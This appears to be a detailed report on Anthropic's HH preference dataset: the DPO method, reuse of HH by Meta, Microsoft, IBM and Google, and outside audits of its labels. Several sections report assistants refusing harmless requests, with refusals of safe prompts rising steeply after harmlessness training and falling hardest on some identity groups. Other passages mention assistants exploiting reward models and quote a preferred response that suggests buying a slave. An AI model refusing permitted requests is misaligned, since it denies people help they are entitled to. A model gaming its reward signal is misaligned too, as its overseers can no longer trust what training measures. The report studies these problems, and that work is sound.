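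Even so, the replication worked. Human labelers preferred the PPO models to supervised models of the same size at least 60% of the time, even at 160 million parameters.

Havrilla and colleagues also addressed the alignment tax in their trlX experiments, which compared versions of the same 20-billion-parameter model. OpenAI had reported an alignment tax for InstructGPT, while Anthropic had found small gains for its larger models.

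| Version | Predicting a passage's last word | Trivia | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 72% | 26% | 48% |
| Supervised training | 51% | 4% | 38% |
| Supervised training, then PPO | 53% | 4% | 38% |
| PPO without supervised training | 62% | 23% | 47% |

The researchers concluded that the tax comes mainly from the supervised stage, which would explain why the two companies disagreed. This is plausible, but their comparison does not isolate the cause, because they used a learning rate about ten times higher for supervised training than for PPO, and with PPO they changed only eight of the model's layers. Some of the collapse on trivia may also be due to style, since a model that has learned to chat may no longer give the short answers the test requires. Outsiders could investigate the question only because they had Anthropic's data and an open base model.

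### How DPO does without reinforcement learning

In May 2023, Stanford researchers published a method that leaves out the most troublesome step. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the RLHF objective has an exact solution, and that a developer can use this solution to train a language model on preference pairs directly. The derivation starts from that objective, the average reward minus the penalty for drift. For any prompt x, the model is trying to maximize the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). The best possible model turns out to be

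π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

This formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 20 times larger for a response that scores 0.3 points more than another. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The formula is no use for training as it stands, because calculating Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every response the model could possibly write. But it is possible to turn it around, by taking logarithms, and express the reward in terms of the best model:

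r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model predicts people's choices only from the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they have the same Z(x), and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the ordinary reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_chosen|x) / π_ref(y_chosen|x)) − β log(π(y_rejected|x) / π_ref(y_rejected|x))).

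The formula contains only probabilities that the two language models can calculate. The language model being trained takes the place of the reward model, so training it to predict the workers' choices also trains it to write better responses.

Suppose during training the chosen response becomes about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the starting model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are +2 and −3. With β at 0.1, the margin between the responses is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the model in effect predicts a 62% chance that a worker would prefer the chosen response, and the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. At the start of training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was 0.69. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the loss would be 0.97.

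Each adjustment raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that is larger the more wrong the model's ranking is. In the example the weight is 0.38, and with the log-ratios reversed it would be 0.62. Rafailov and colleagues found that this weighting matters. When they tried a cruder method without it on the summarization task, the model's output degenerated, and one summary consisted mostly of the word "when".

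The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so −1 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one would also give 0.47, even though the chosen response would have become less likely than it was before training. DPO teaches the model which of two responses is better, and the probability it takes from the rejected one may go to a third response that nobody has judged.

The equivalence with RLHF also holds only for the best possible model, which neither method reaches in practice. In RLHF, the reward model scores new responses that the language model writes during training, whereas DPO learns only from preference pairs that have already been collected. The DPO paper tested the method on models of up to 6 billion parameters. It left open how well DPO handles unfamiliar prompts and how over-optimization shows up without a separate reward model.

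### The experiment on HH

Rafailov and colleagues used HH to test DPO on conversation. DPO's derivation assumes that the response pairs come from the starting model, but Anthropic had not released the models that wrote HH's responses. The researchers therefore first trained an open base model, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, on HH's chosen responses so that it would at least write in a similar way. They then used this trained model as both the starting point and the frozen copy for DPO.

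For the test they used HH conversations with a single exchange. GPT-4 saw the new model's response next to the one that Anthropic's worker had chosen, in random order, and decided which was more helpful. The same test covered four alternatives:

- the base model with two example conversations in its prompt
- the model trained only on the chosen responses
- that model writing 128 responses to each question, with a reward model picking the best
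- an RLHF model that trlX's developers had trained on HH with PPO.

The paper shows the win rates in a chart but gives no figures in the text. DPO was the only practical method that did better than the chosen responses. Picking the best of 128 responses did about as well as DPO or slightly worse, but it requires generating 128 responses for every one the user sees.

The comparison with PPO matters most, but it is the weakest part of the experiment. Rafailov and colleagues could not find a prompt or setting that made the trlX model better than the base 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, so they used the best of 128 responses as a rough stand-in for good PPO training. The trlX model's poor result is hard to reconcile with the trlX paper, in which human labelers preferred PPO, although the baselines and judges were different. Open-source PPO training could evidently still go wrong in 2023, even when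 run by the people who wrote the software.

There are also reasons to doubt GPT-4's judgments here. One user in the test set asks for help with an essay on the Civil Rights Movement. In the response the worker chose, the assistant doubts that it can write an essay but offers to help plan one. The DPO model produces a long paragraph that dates the movement from the 1950s to the 1980s, credits it with the rise of the "Civil Rights Movements", and stops at the length limit. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's response for its detail. The researchers checked GPT-4 against human judges only for summaries, where it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

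The evidence from summarization is better, because the researchers could give DPO and PPO the same starting model and OpenAI's released comparisons. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The case for using DPO in conversation therefore rests partly on its results in summarization. Even so, the method was attractive because a small team could now get results roughly comparable to RLHF without its most difficult step.

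### Why free data and a simpler algorithm mattered together

Preference labels had been by far the largest expense for a small group. Lambert estimated that they could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Reinforcement learning in Microsoft's example cost less than $300, as did all of Koala's training, not counting the base models. MosaicML spent about $200,000 on its own base model, but others could start from LLaMA, Pythia or Meta's OPT for free.

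PPO remained hard to run even with free data. A newcomer had to choose the batch size, rescale the rewards, notice when the model was exploiting the reward model, and get many small details of the code right. This takes experience, and the cause of a failed run is not always clear. The DPO loss takes fewer than ten lines of code, which Rafailov and colleagues printed in their appendix along with default settings. They got their results with almost no tuning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

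DPO also requires less computing. It needs only two language models in memory, the one being trained and the frozen copy, and neither has to generate responses during training. Other methods were already reducing the computing required. LoRA, for example, trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. In a trlX test on HH's helpfulness data, it shortened a training run for a 6.9-billion-parameter model from 286 minutes to 58 on the same 16 GPUs.

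But DPO still needs preference pairs, and without public ones it would have been of little use to a group that could not pay for labels. HH meant that a student with access to a few GPUs could download a base model, the comparisons and the code, and train an assistant on human preferences in a day or so. The assistant would not necessarily be a good one, because the responses in HH came from Anthropic's models of 2021 and early 2022, and Koala's results suggest that ChatGPT's responses were better training data.

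### HH as a test for algorithms

Researchers proposing a new preference-learning method have to show that it beats the old ones, and the comparison means little unless the methods are trained on the same preference data. HH made this easy because its pairs are fixed, already split into training and test sets, and numerous enough to train on, and a small open model can learn from them. The DPO paper also gave researchers a complete experiment to copy, with a named base model, published settings and a judge that anyone could pay to use.

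People were using HH this way before DPO appeared. The February 2023 trlX example also included ILQL (implicit language Q-learning), which learns from existing conversations without generating new ones. It gives each chosen response a reward of +1 and each rejected response −1. Havrilla and colleagues found that these simple labels worked better than a reward model's scores, probably because the reward model sometimes ranked the rejected response higher. Labelers preferred ILQL's responses to the supervised model's at least 60% of the time, and ILQL used a small fraction of the compute PPO needed. On the standard tests, the 20-billion-parameter ILQL model averaged 48%, the same as the base model.

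Software companies helped make HH the usual starting point. NVIDIA's guide to its own RLHF library recommends beginning with HH, and its later tutorial runs PPO on it. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) still described the dataset as widely used. HH has also remained in use longer than the models it was made with. For *Olmo-HH-Helpful*, the Hugging Face user xiaoqingsun004 applied DPO with part of HH's helpfulness data to Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI whose technical report dates from December 2025. The same user trained other versions on halves of the data, sorted by how the pairs scored on qualities such as "methodical rigor".

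A good result on HH is easy to over-interpret. In the DPO experiment, a model wins by beating a response that a worker preferred in 2021 or 2022, which gets easier as assistants improve. The labels are also noisy, so an algorithm that predicts those workers' choices more accurately may not be a better way to train an assistant.

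## Use in other companies' models, from Llama 2 on

Unlike most of the groups that began using HH in early 2023, Meta could afford to collect many labels of its own. Its paid labelers supplied more than a million comparisons for the chat assistants in Llama 2, a family of open-weight models released in July 2023. Meta's researchers used Anthropic's comparisons as well. Microsoft, IBM, NVIDIA and Google have also described using Anthropic's data, in some cases for quite different purposes.

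### Four kinds of use

When a company's report mentions Anthropic's work, the connection may be close or very slight. It is closest when the company says it trained a model on HH. Some companies kept the prompts that Anthropic's workers had written, discarded the responses and labels, and used the prompts to build a safety filter, a separate model that checks conversations for harmful content. A company may adopt a method from one of the papers without using any data. Some reports only cite the work, which shows that the researchers knew of it but not that they used it.

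Similar methods alone do not show that a company copied Anthropic, because OpenAI had published much of the same procedure. The table therefore lists a method as adopted only if the company credits Anthropic for it.

| Developer | What it built | What it took from Anthropic | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2-Chat, an assistant | HH comparisons, for its reward models | Data used in training |
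| Meta | Llama 2-Chat | Context distillation | Method adopted |
| Microsoft | Phi-3 and Phi-4-Mini, small assistants | HH, with changes | Data used in training |
| IBM | granite.13b.instruct, an assistant for businesses | HH, for supervised training | Data used in training |
| Google | Experimental versions of its PaLM 2 model | HH's harmlessness comparisons | Data used in training (research only) |
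| Meta, NVIDIA, IBM | Llama Guard, Aegis and Granite Guardian, safety filters | Prompts from the harmlessness data | Prompts reused |
| NVIDIA | Aegis | Constitutional AI, as related work | Citation only |

### Anthropic's share of Llama 2's comparisons

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists 122,387 helpfulness comparisons and 43,966 harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic, nearly all of HH. Together they make up 5.7% of the 2,919,326 comparisons Meta assembled for its reward models. Meta's own labelers supplied just under half of the total, more than a million comparisons came from Stack Exchange, and the rest came from four smaller public collections, including OpenAI's summarization data.

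HH's importance is hard to judge from that percentage. Anthropic's conversations are fairly short, so they account for only about 2% of the text. But Meta was building a chat assistant, and HH was the only public collection on the list with multi-turn conversations and the only one with a part devoted to harmlessness.

HH probably mattered most at the beginning. Meta's own comparisons arrived in weekly batches, and the researchers trained early versions of their reward models on the public datasets while the labelers were still working. This let Meta start sooner, though the researchers do not estimate how much time it saved.

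Once Meta had enough comparisons of its own, it had a reason to drop the public ones. Its reward models had to judge responses from Llama 2-Chat, but the responses in HH came from Anthropic's models. Training on them might have made the reward models worse at judging Llama 2-Chat, a problem known as negative transfer. Touvron and colleagues saw no sign of this, so they kept the public data, which they thought might help the reward models generalize and make them harder for the assistant to exploit. The lack of harm does not show that the data helped.

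Meta's Llama 2 team set aside millions of public examples of good answers and got notably better results from a much smaller number that it had commissioned, eventually 27,540. Public comparisons of answers were evidently more useful than public examples, at least as an addition to a large private collection of comparisons.

To guard against over-optimization, the researchers also trained a more general reward model on a variety of public datasets and used it to check their own reward model. They had not yet seen the two diverge.

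### Meta's two reward models

Anthropic had trained a single reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and had found that the two can conflict. Touvron and colleagues cite that finding as their reason for training a separate reward model for each.

Meta trained the helpfulness model on all of its own helpfulness comparisons, plus equal parts of its safety comparisons and the public data. Anthropic's HH data makes up about 11% of the public comparisons, so if Meta sampled evenly from them, HH was a small share of this model's training data.

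HH had a larger role in the safety model. Meta trained it on all of its own safety comparisons and all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, with helpfulness data making up a tenth of the mixture. The helpfulness data particularly improved accuracy on pairs in which both responses were safe, which made up 47% of Meta's safety data. Both responses were unsafe in another 35% of pairs, and labelers chose a safe response over an unsafe one in the remaining 18%.

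Meta's labelers also recorded how much better the chosen response was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. The researchers added this to the usual loss as a margin m:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.0 more than the rejected one. The loss is 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so the margin makes training push the scores further apart. Meta used larger margins for pairs in which one response was clearly better.

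During reinforcement learning, the safety model's score replaced the helpfulness model's score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to provoke an unsafe response, or if the safety score was below 0.15. On Meta's test data, 89% of the responses below this threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses fell below it. HH therefore contributed most visibly to Llama 2's safety training.

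### How Meta's reward models compared with open ones

Meta compared its reward models with two open ones and with GPT-4, which it prompted to choose the better answer. The table shows how often each model's choice matched the human one on four of the test sets.

| Reward model | Meta, helpfulness | Meta, safety | Anthropic, helpfulness | Anthropic, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's helpfulness model | 63.2% | 62.8% | 72.0% | 71.0% |
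| Meta's safety model | 56.2% | 64.5% | 55.4% | 74.7% |
| OpenAssistant | 53.8% | 53.4% | 67.7% | 68.4% |
| SteamSHP-XL (Stanford) | 52.8% | 43.8% | 66.8% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4 | 58.6% | 58.1% | not tested | not tested |

OpenAssistant's reward model was trained on HH and did reasonably well on Anthropic's comparisons, but it was barely better than guessing on Meta's. GPT-4 did better on Meta's comparisons without any training for the task. Meta still needed its own labels, because a reward model trained on HH would have been unreliable at rating Llama 2-Chat's responses, at least if it was as small as OpenAssistant's.

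The tests on Meta's data favour Meta, which had trained its reward models on similar comparisons. The tests on Anthropic's helpful and harmless (HH) data are fairer, since Meta and OpenAssistant had both trained their models on HH. On Anthropic's tests, Meta's better model led OpenAssistant's by about four percentage points on helpfulness and six on harmlessness, though some of that lead may be due to its larger size.

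Meta's scores on its own data look low because many of the pairs were nearly ties. The safety model's choice matched the labelers' 94% of the time when they had called one response significantly better, and 55% of the time when they had seen almost no difference.

The finished assistant was competitive with ChatGPT. On about 4,000 prompts, human raters preferred the largest Llama 2-Chat model 36% of the time and called a tie 31.5% of the time. Touvron and colleagues did not report training a version without HH, so HH's effect on this result is unknown. It was probably small, because Meta had more than eight times as many comparisons of its own, and these covered responses from the models it was training.

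### The methods Meta credited to Anthropic

Meta adopted context distillation from Anthropic's 2021 paper but used it for safety, whereas Anthropic had wanted to avoid placing a long prompt before every conversation. Meta's researchers placed a short instruction, such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", before prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, then trained the model to give the resulting safer responses without the instruction.

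This sometimes made good responses worse by making them vague or too focused on generic concerns. It also led to more unnecessary refusals of ordinary requests. The researchers therefore used it only on the provocative prompts, and kept a new response only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

Context distillation also inspired Meta's Ghost Attention technique. Early versions of Llama 2-Chat would forget an instruction such as "act as Napoleon" after a few turns. To prevent this, the researchers attached the instruction to every user message while generating sample conversations, then trained the model on those conversations with the instruction kept only at the start. The model could then follow an instruction for more than 20 turns.

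Meta also cites Anthropic for rejection sampling, along with an earlier paper by other researchers that had the same idea. Meta went further by training the assistant on the responses that the reward model picked. Its first few RLHF versions used only this method, and later ones added PPO. But Meta credits OpenAI for the basic reward-model loss and the reinforcement-learning scheme.

Meta's procedure also resembles Anthropic's in ways that Meta does not acknowledge. For example, both companies collected new comparisons as their assistants improved, and Meta had its labelers choose the safer response, as Anthropic had advised. Meta may have followed that advice or simply found this the more natural way to set up the task.

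### Microsoft's Phi models

Microsoft's Phi-3 models, first released in April 2024, include a 3.8-billion-parameter version small enough to run on a phone. According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), the company used two public preference datasets, HH and BeaverTails, in their safety training. It used the same datasets for the larger Phi-3 models and the later Phi-3.5-MoE.

Chehbouni and colleagues explain that BeaverTails was also made using Anthropic's HH. Annotators checked question-and-answer pairs for 14 kinds of harm, then ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Microsoft therefore used Anthropic's material both directly and through a dataset derived from it.

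*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes several changes Microsoft made to the public datasets, including having GPT-4 write new responses. If GPT-4 replaced both responses in a pair, only the prompt came from Anthropic, and the original worker's judgment no longer applied. Microsoft does not say what proportion of responses it replaced, so the grade "data used in training" may overstate how much of HH remained.

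Microsoft mixed the safety data with ordinary preference data and used the mixture in both supervised training and DPO. Its red team then attacked the models, and the developers created new training data to correct the faults it found. After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful responses on average to the red team's prompts. This reduction can't be credited to HH, because the later rounds added Microsoft's own data aimed at specific weaknesses.

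The models were also too cautious. Phi-3-mini refused 23% of the harmless requests in a public test called XSTest, compared with about 2% for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Microsoft's previous model, Phi-2, refused less than 1% of the harmless requests, but also less than 2% of the harmful ones. Phi-3-mini refused 75% of the harmful requests. The safety training probably caused both increases, though Microsoft does not report how much HH contributed to either.

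Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (March 2025) still cites HH and describes the same two datasets, again with changes. By then Microsoft had used machine translation to extend its safety data to more languages, so some requests that Anthropic's workers typed in English may have helped train a model in other languages.

A later model in the series suggests that newer datasets were replacing HH. The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) names Hateful Memes, VLGuard, Think-in-Safety and WildGuard among its open safety data, but not HH. HH would be of little help with images, which this model also handles, so Microsoft may not have abandoned it for text models.

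### IBM's Granite models

IBM trained one of its Granite assistants on HH but apparently did not use it for the later version of another. IBM's *granite foundation models* lists "Anthropic's human preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness" among the supervised training data for version 2 of granite.13b.instruct, a 13-billion-parameter model. The other sources were Dolly, part of a public instruction collection called Flan, a dataset called Instructv3 and some synthetic data. Like MosaicML, IBM used HH as examples for the model to imitate.

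For version 2.1 of granite.13b.chat, IBM started from its base model and used synthetic data it had generated itself. There is some evidence that IBM had also used HH in contrastive fine-tuning, which trains on bad examples as well as good ones. According to the blogger habanoz's notes on a Granite paper, IBM took samples from HH, filtered them with OpenAssistant's reward model, and got the bad examples from a deliberately misaligned model. IBM's *Granite 基盤モデル* (2023), a Japanese translation of its technical paper, lists contrastive fine-tuning as a keyword. This confirms that IBM worked on the method, but the details about HH are second-hand.

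IBM also used HH to evaluate models. It asked Granite and several competing models questions designed to provoke harmful answers, then scored the answers with a reward model trained on HH. IBM chose this reward model because it was open source and the researchers had checked its accuracy by hand.

These scores may have been biased, because Llama 2-Chat and granite.13b.instruct had trained on HH, the same data as their judge. They may have learned to give answers that Anthropic's workers liked, which is not quite the same as learning to be harmless. Without special instructions, the largest Llama 2-Chat model scored highest, which is consistent with such a bias. But granite.13b.chat, whose training data were synthetic, came second, so a model could do well without training on HH.

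### Google's experiments

Google used HH in an experiment, which does not show that the company used the data in a product. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested whether LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources, could replace full training in RLHF. One of their six datasets was HH's harmlessness data, which they used to train reward models and assistants based on Google's PaLM 2.

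A reward model trained with LoRA agreed with the human choices about 79% of the time, compared with 77% for full training, and needed less than half the memory. A larger PaLM 2 model then judged whether each assistant's responses were harmless. The largest of the three assistants gave harmless responses 75.5% of the time after supervised training, 96.6% after full reinforcement learning and up to 98.2% after reinforcement learning with LoRA.

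These percentages are weak evidence of the assistants' quality, because a model that refused every request could score 100%. Sidahmed and colleagues trained separate models for helpfulness, using a Stanford dataset instead of HH. The results do show that HH remained useful to researchers at a company that could easily have collected its own data.

### Prompts for safety filters

A safety filter has to decide whether a single message or response is acceptable. HH's labels are poorly suited to this because they only show which of two responses is better, and the better one may still be harmful, as it was in over a third of Meta's safety pairs. But a filter also needs examples of people trying to misuse an assistant, and Anthropic's workers had supplied thousands of these.

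For *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) took only the first message of each conversation in Anthropic's harmlessness data. They used a version of Llama to generate new responses, some cooperative and some refusing, and Meta's red team labelled every prompt and response. They used three quarters of the resulting 13,997 prompt-response pairs for training. Llama Guard takes a list of forbidden categories followed by a conversation, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", with the violated categories if the label is "unsafe".

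Meta's red team judged 52% of the prompts to be safe. That share is surprisingly high, because the people who wrote the prompts were trying to provoke a model, but some of them may have opened with something innocent, and Meta's list had only six categories of harm.

It is not entirely clear which Anthropic release Meta used. Inan and colleagues describe it as preference data, which suggests the HH dataset, but they cite the paper that introduced the red-team transcripts. Both datasets came from the same kind of session, so the prompts would have been similar either way.

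NVIDIA's researchers built their filter in much the same way. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) identifies the online copy of HH as the source of the prompts. A model from the French company Mistral responded to them, and twelve annotators labelled the results. The dataset had grown to 26,541 examples by the time of the paper.

The researchers used 11,000 of these to train several filters. Two of the filters started from Llama Guard, so they had learned from Anthropic's prompts at both stages of training. On a set of 100 clearly dangerous prompts, the original Llama Guard was right 87% of the time, and the two new versions were right 98% and 100% of the time. On a standard measure of how well a filter separates harmful from harmless text, the new versions scored slightly higher than the original on one broader public test and about the same on another.

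IBM similarly used the harmlessness data to train its own filter. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) paired opening prompts from that data with responses from three models, two of them IBM's. Three people independently labelled each of the resulting 7,000 pairs. The researchers trained an early filter on these labels, ran it on further examples from HH, and sent the annotators the 1,000 for which its confidence was closest to 50%. They also added synthetic data.

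None of these three filters depended on the choices Anthropic's workers had made between responses, so their developers could have used a plain list of the prompts just as well. These cases show the value of releasing human-written attacks, but they are little evidence that HH taught rivals how to build capable assistants.

### Constitutional AI and the limits of company reports

Ghosh and colleagues also mention Constitutional AI, but only as an alternative to filtering. They consider such training methods very resource-intensive and object that developers must specify the harmful content in advance. The citation is evidence only that they knew of the method.

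Meta's context distillation resembles the first stage of Constitutional AI, in which a model also trains on safer versions of its own responses. But Meta obtained the safer responses by adding an instruction to the prompt, not by asking the model to criticize and revise its first attempt. Meta also trained its safety reward model on human comparisons, whereas Constitutional AI uses a model's judgments. Llama 2 is therefore not an example of Constitutional AI.

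Reports like these can show that a company used Anthropic's work, but a company may also have used it without reporting it. Anyone could download HH, and many companies don't publish a list of their training data. Others use phrases such as "public safety datasets" that could include it. Searching for the name hh-rlhf would also miss reports like Phi-3's, which refers to HH by a general description and a citation. A developer might also use Anthropic's prompts without knowing it, by training on BeaverTails or another derived dataset.

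The published cases may also overstate HH's role in training. A company reveals little by naming a dataset that its competitors already have, but it has reason to protect its own comparison data.

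## What outsiders found when they examined the data

Anyone could download HH and read what Anthropic's workers had chosen, and researchers at universities and other companies have examined it closely since 2024. Bai and colleagues had already disclosed some of the faults these researchers reported. They wrote in 2022 that they agreed with their own workers only about 63% of the time, had let the workers decide what "harmful" meant, and had early models that refused too much. The later studies measured how common such problems were and how they affected models, and found others that Anthropic does not seem to have noticed.

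### The responses that workers chose as harmless

Chehbouni and colleagues, at McGill University and the Canadian research institute Mila, believed that theirs was the first outside audit of any preference dataset. They read 400 conversations from the harmlessness data to settle on a set of categories. They then labelled a random 4,200 of the roughly 42,000 responses that HH marks as the less harmful of a pair. They accepted the workers' view of what counted as a harmful request and looked only at how the assistant had dealt with it:

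- Acceptable (11.8%): the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request.
- Unhelpful (44.5%): the response was harmless only because the assistant had failed, for example by repeating the question, misunderstanding it or writing nonsense.
- Harmful (43.7%): the assistant answered the request or expressed harmful opinions about a minority group.

In one of the harmful conversations, a user wants to pay an illegal immigrant off the books, and the assistant suggests buying a slave on the dark web. This is the preferred response in HH.

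The workers may have chosen carefully, since the other response in these pairs was apparently even worse. Pairs of harmful responses were common because Anthropic's procedure continued each red-teaming conversation from the more harmful response. Bai and colleagues had admitted that the data contained hardly any thoughtful replies to people with bad intentions, but they had not counted them. Meta's own safety comparisons also included many pairs in which both responses were unsafe.

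How much this matters depends on how a developer uses the data. A reward model can learn something from a comparison of two terrible responses if one is slightly better. But a developer that trains an assistant to imitate the chosen responses, as IBM did, risks making it confused or harmful. DPO usually starts with a round of imitation too. Research has also confirmed that people can deliberately use the data to train harmful models.

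The audit's own labels are fairly noisy. The authors labelled the conversations themselves, with only one person reading each. When they labelled 400 conversations a second time, agreement was only moderate (0.50, where 1 is perfect). In one conversation, the assistant wished that the Black Lives Matter movement were less confrontational, which one reader considered harmful and another acceptable. The totals barely changed, however, with 54 acceptable responses in one round and 60 in the other, so the overall proportions are more trustworthy than the label on any one conversation.

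The requests also varied widely in seriousness. Some workers asked about rape or how to get an unmarked gun, while others asked what the assistant would write in alphabet soup or whether time only flows forward. HH does not record how serious a request is, so training gives silly and violent requests equal weight.

### Needless refusals

To see what models learn from HH, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three base models on three versions of it. One version had only the helpfulness data, one had all the data, and one left out every pair whose prompt mentioned any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They used DPO with the settings from the original DPO paper. They tested the models on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe prompts. The table shows how often each model refused.

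| Base model | Prompts | Helpfulness data only | All of HH | HH without identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Safe | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-2 Large | Unsafe | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Safe | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Unsafe | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Safe | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |
| OPT 2.7B | Unsafe | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

After training on the harmlessness data, models that had refused almost nothing refused about half of the unsafe prompts, but they also refused between 16% and 34% of the safe ones.

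The rate of these refusals varied by group. In a second test, the researchers rewrote each of XSTest's 50 prompts about discrimination for 50 identity terms. The GPT-2 model trained on all of HH refused 92% of the safe prompts about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with the word "young" and 20% of those with "older". Anthropic had warned of excessive refusals in general, but the researchers seem to have discovered the link to particular groups themselves.

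The likely cause is that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness data, where workers were trying to provoke racist replies, while "old" and "young" appear more often in ordinary requests for help. A model may learn to treat the word as a sign of danger. The version without identity terms supports this explanation, because it left out only about 4% of the training pairs, yet the models trained on it refused fewer safe prompts for almost every group. The evidence is not conclusive. These models also refused fewer unsafe prompts, so they may have become less cautious overall, and Pythia's refusals of XSTest's safe prompts did not fall.

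The refusal counts are crude because a program searched the responses for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and so counted confused apologies as refusals. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the responses from GPT-2 trained on all of HH, but in 0.1% of those from GPT-2 trained on the helpfulness data. The researchers noticed many replies like "I'm so sorry I don't understand", which probably come from the failed responses that make up almost half of HH's chosen responses. So some of the apparent caution was incompetence that the models had copied from HH.

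The three base models were also small and old. The researchers chose them because they had no extensive safety training, which makes it easier to attribute the refusals to HH. The choice also makes the percentages a poor guide to how HH would affect a large modern model. Bai and colleagues had found that larger reward models were better at reconciling helpfulness with harmlessness, so a larger assistant might refuse less often.

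### How many labels are wrong?

When Anthropic's researchers and workers disagreed about a pair, either could have been wrong. Later studies have tried to find the wrong labels, mostly by using language models.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH, each with the pairs in a different order. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, meaning the models gave a higher average score to the response the worker had rejected, even though they had trained on that worker's choice.

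Some of these labels look plainly wrong. When a user asked how to study for a test efficiently, the worker chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice. The average gap was −5.86, which the sigmoid function converts to a 0.3% chance that a person would make this choice. In other pairs, the two responses are almost equally good. When one user wanted a running routine, both responses asked what kind, and the average gap was 0.003.

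To check this measure, the researchers had GPT-4 judge pairs kept out of training. It agreed with the workers on 96% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54% of those with gaps near zero, and 16% of the 500 with the lowest gaps. The researchers also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest gaps did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made them useful for training.

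The method would tend to favor majority preferences, though, because the ten models had learned from the same labels they were used to check. A worker's unusual but sincere preference would therefore look like a mistake. *RLTHF* (2025) followed the same approach and reversed 25% of HH's labels. A comparison of models trained by DPO on the old and new labels suggested that the reversals had corrected more labels than they made wrong.

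*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher estimate. Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, flagged 39% of HH, compared with 6% of UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model. But the paper counts 321,600 examples in HH, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so the researchers evidently treated each response as a separate example with its own label. HH's labels compare two responses, so a harmful response that a worker chose because the other was worse will look mislabelled if "chosen" is taken to mean "good". The 39% therefore probably includes many labels that were correct as comparisons.

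The most detailed check comes from Google. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs whose labels conflicted with those of similar conversations. They measured the probability that Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, assigned to the worker's choice, then measured it again after showing the model one of the 15 most similar conversations and its label. They flagged a pair if the example raised or lowered the probability by an unusually large amount compared with other pairs nearby. They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most and judge whether either label was wrong.

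The method flagged 8,500 of the 160,800 training pairs, and Gemini rejected the labels on 32% of those flagged. It rejected 15% of the labels on randomly chosen pairs, which is a better guide to the dataset as a whole. The errors included cases in which workers had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal. After the researchers trained Qwen with DPO, it agreed with only 41% of the labels Gemini had rejected, compared with 71% for a clean sample, although both were in its training data.

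When a label in HH's test data is wrong, a model loses a point for picking the better response. Song and colleagues used one model to find 191 errors among 450 flagged pairs and their neighbours in the test data, then checked again with a model from Meta and one from Anthropic. At least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, but all three agreed on only 38. The models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong, so the 15% estimate might have been quite different with another model as the judge.

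In a single training run, correcting the training labels improved accuracy on the original test data only slightly, from 68.5% to 69.0%. The study collected no new human judgments. The three newer models tested disagreed with the workers about 37% of the time, roughly as often as Anthropic's researchers did in 2022. This suggests that most of the disagreement arises because many pairs have no clearly better response.

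*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) ranked HH's pairs by how strongly they seemed to teach a model to favour long or flattering answers. People then judged a selection of pairs, including the 100 most suspicious, without seeing the original labels. The researchers concluded that such biases are not uncommon in HH, and that many of the suspicious pairs differed clearly in quality, so taste could not explain all the disagreement with the original labels.

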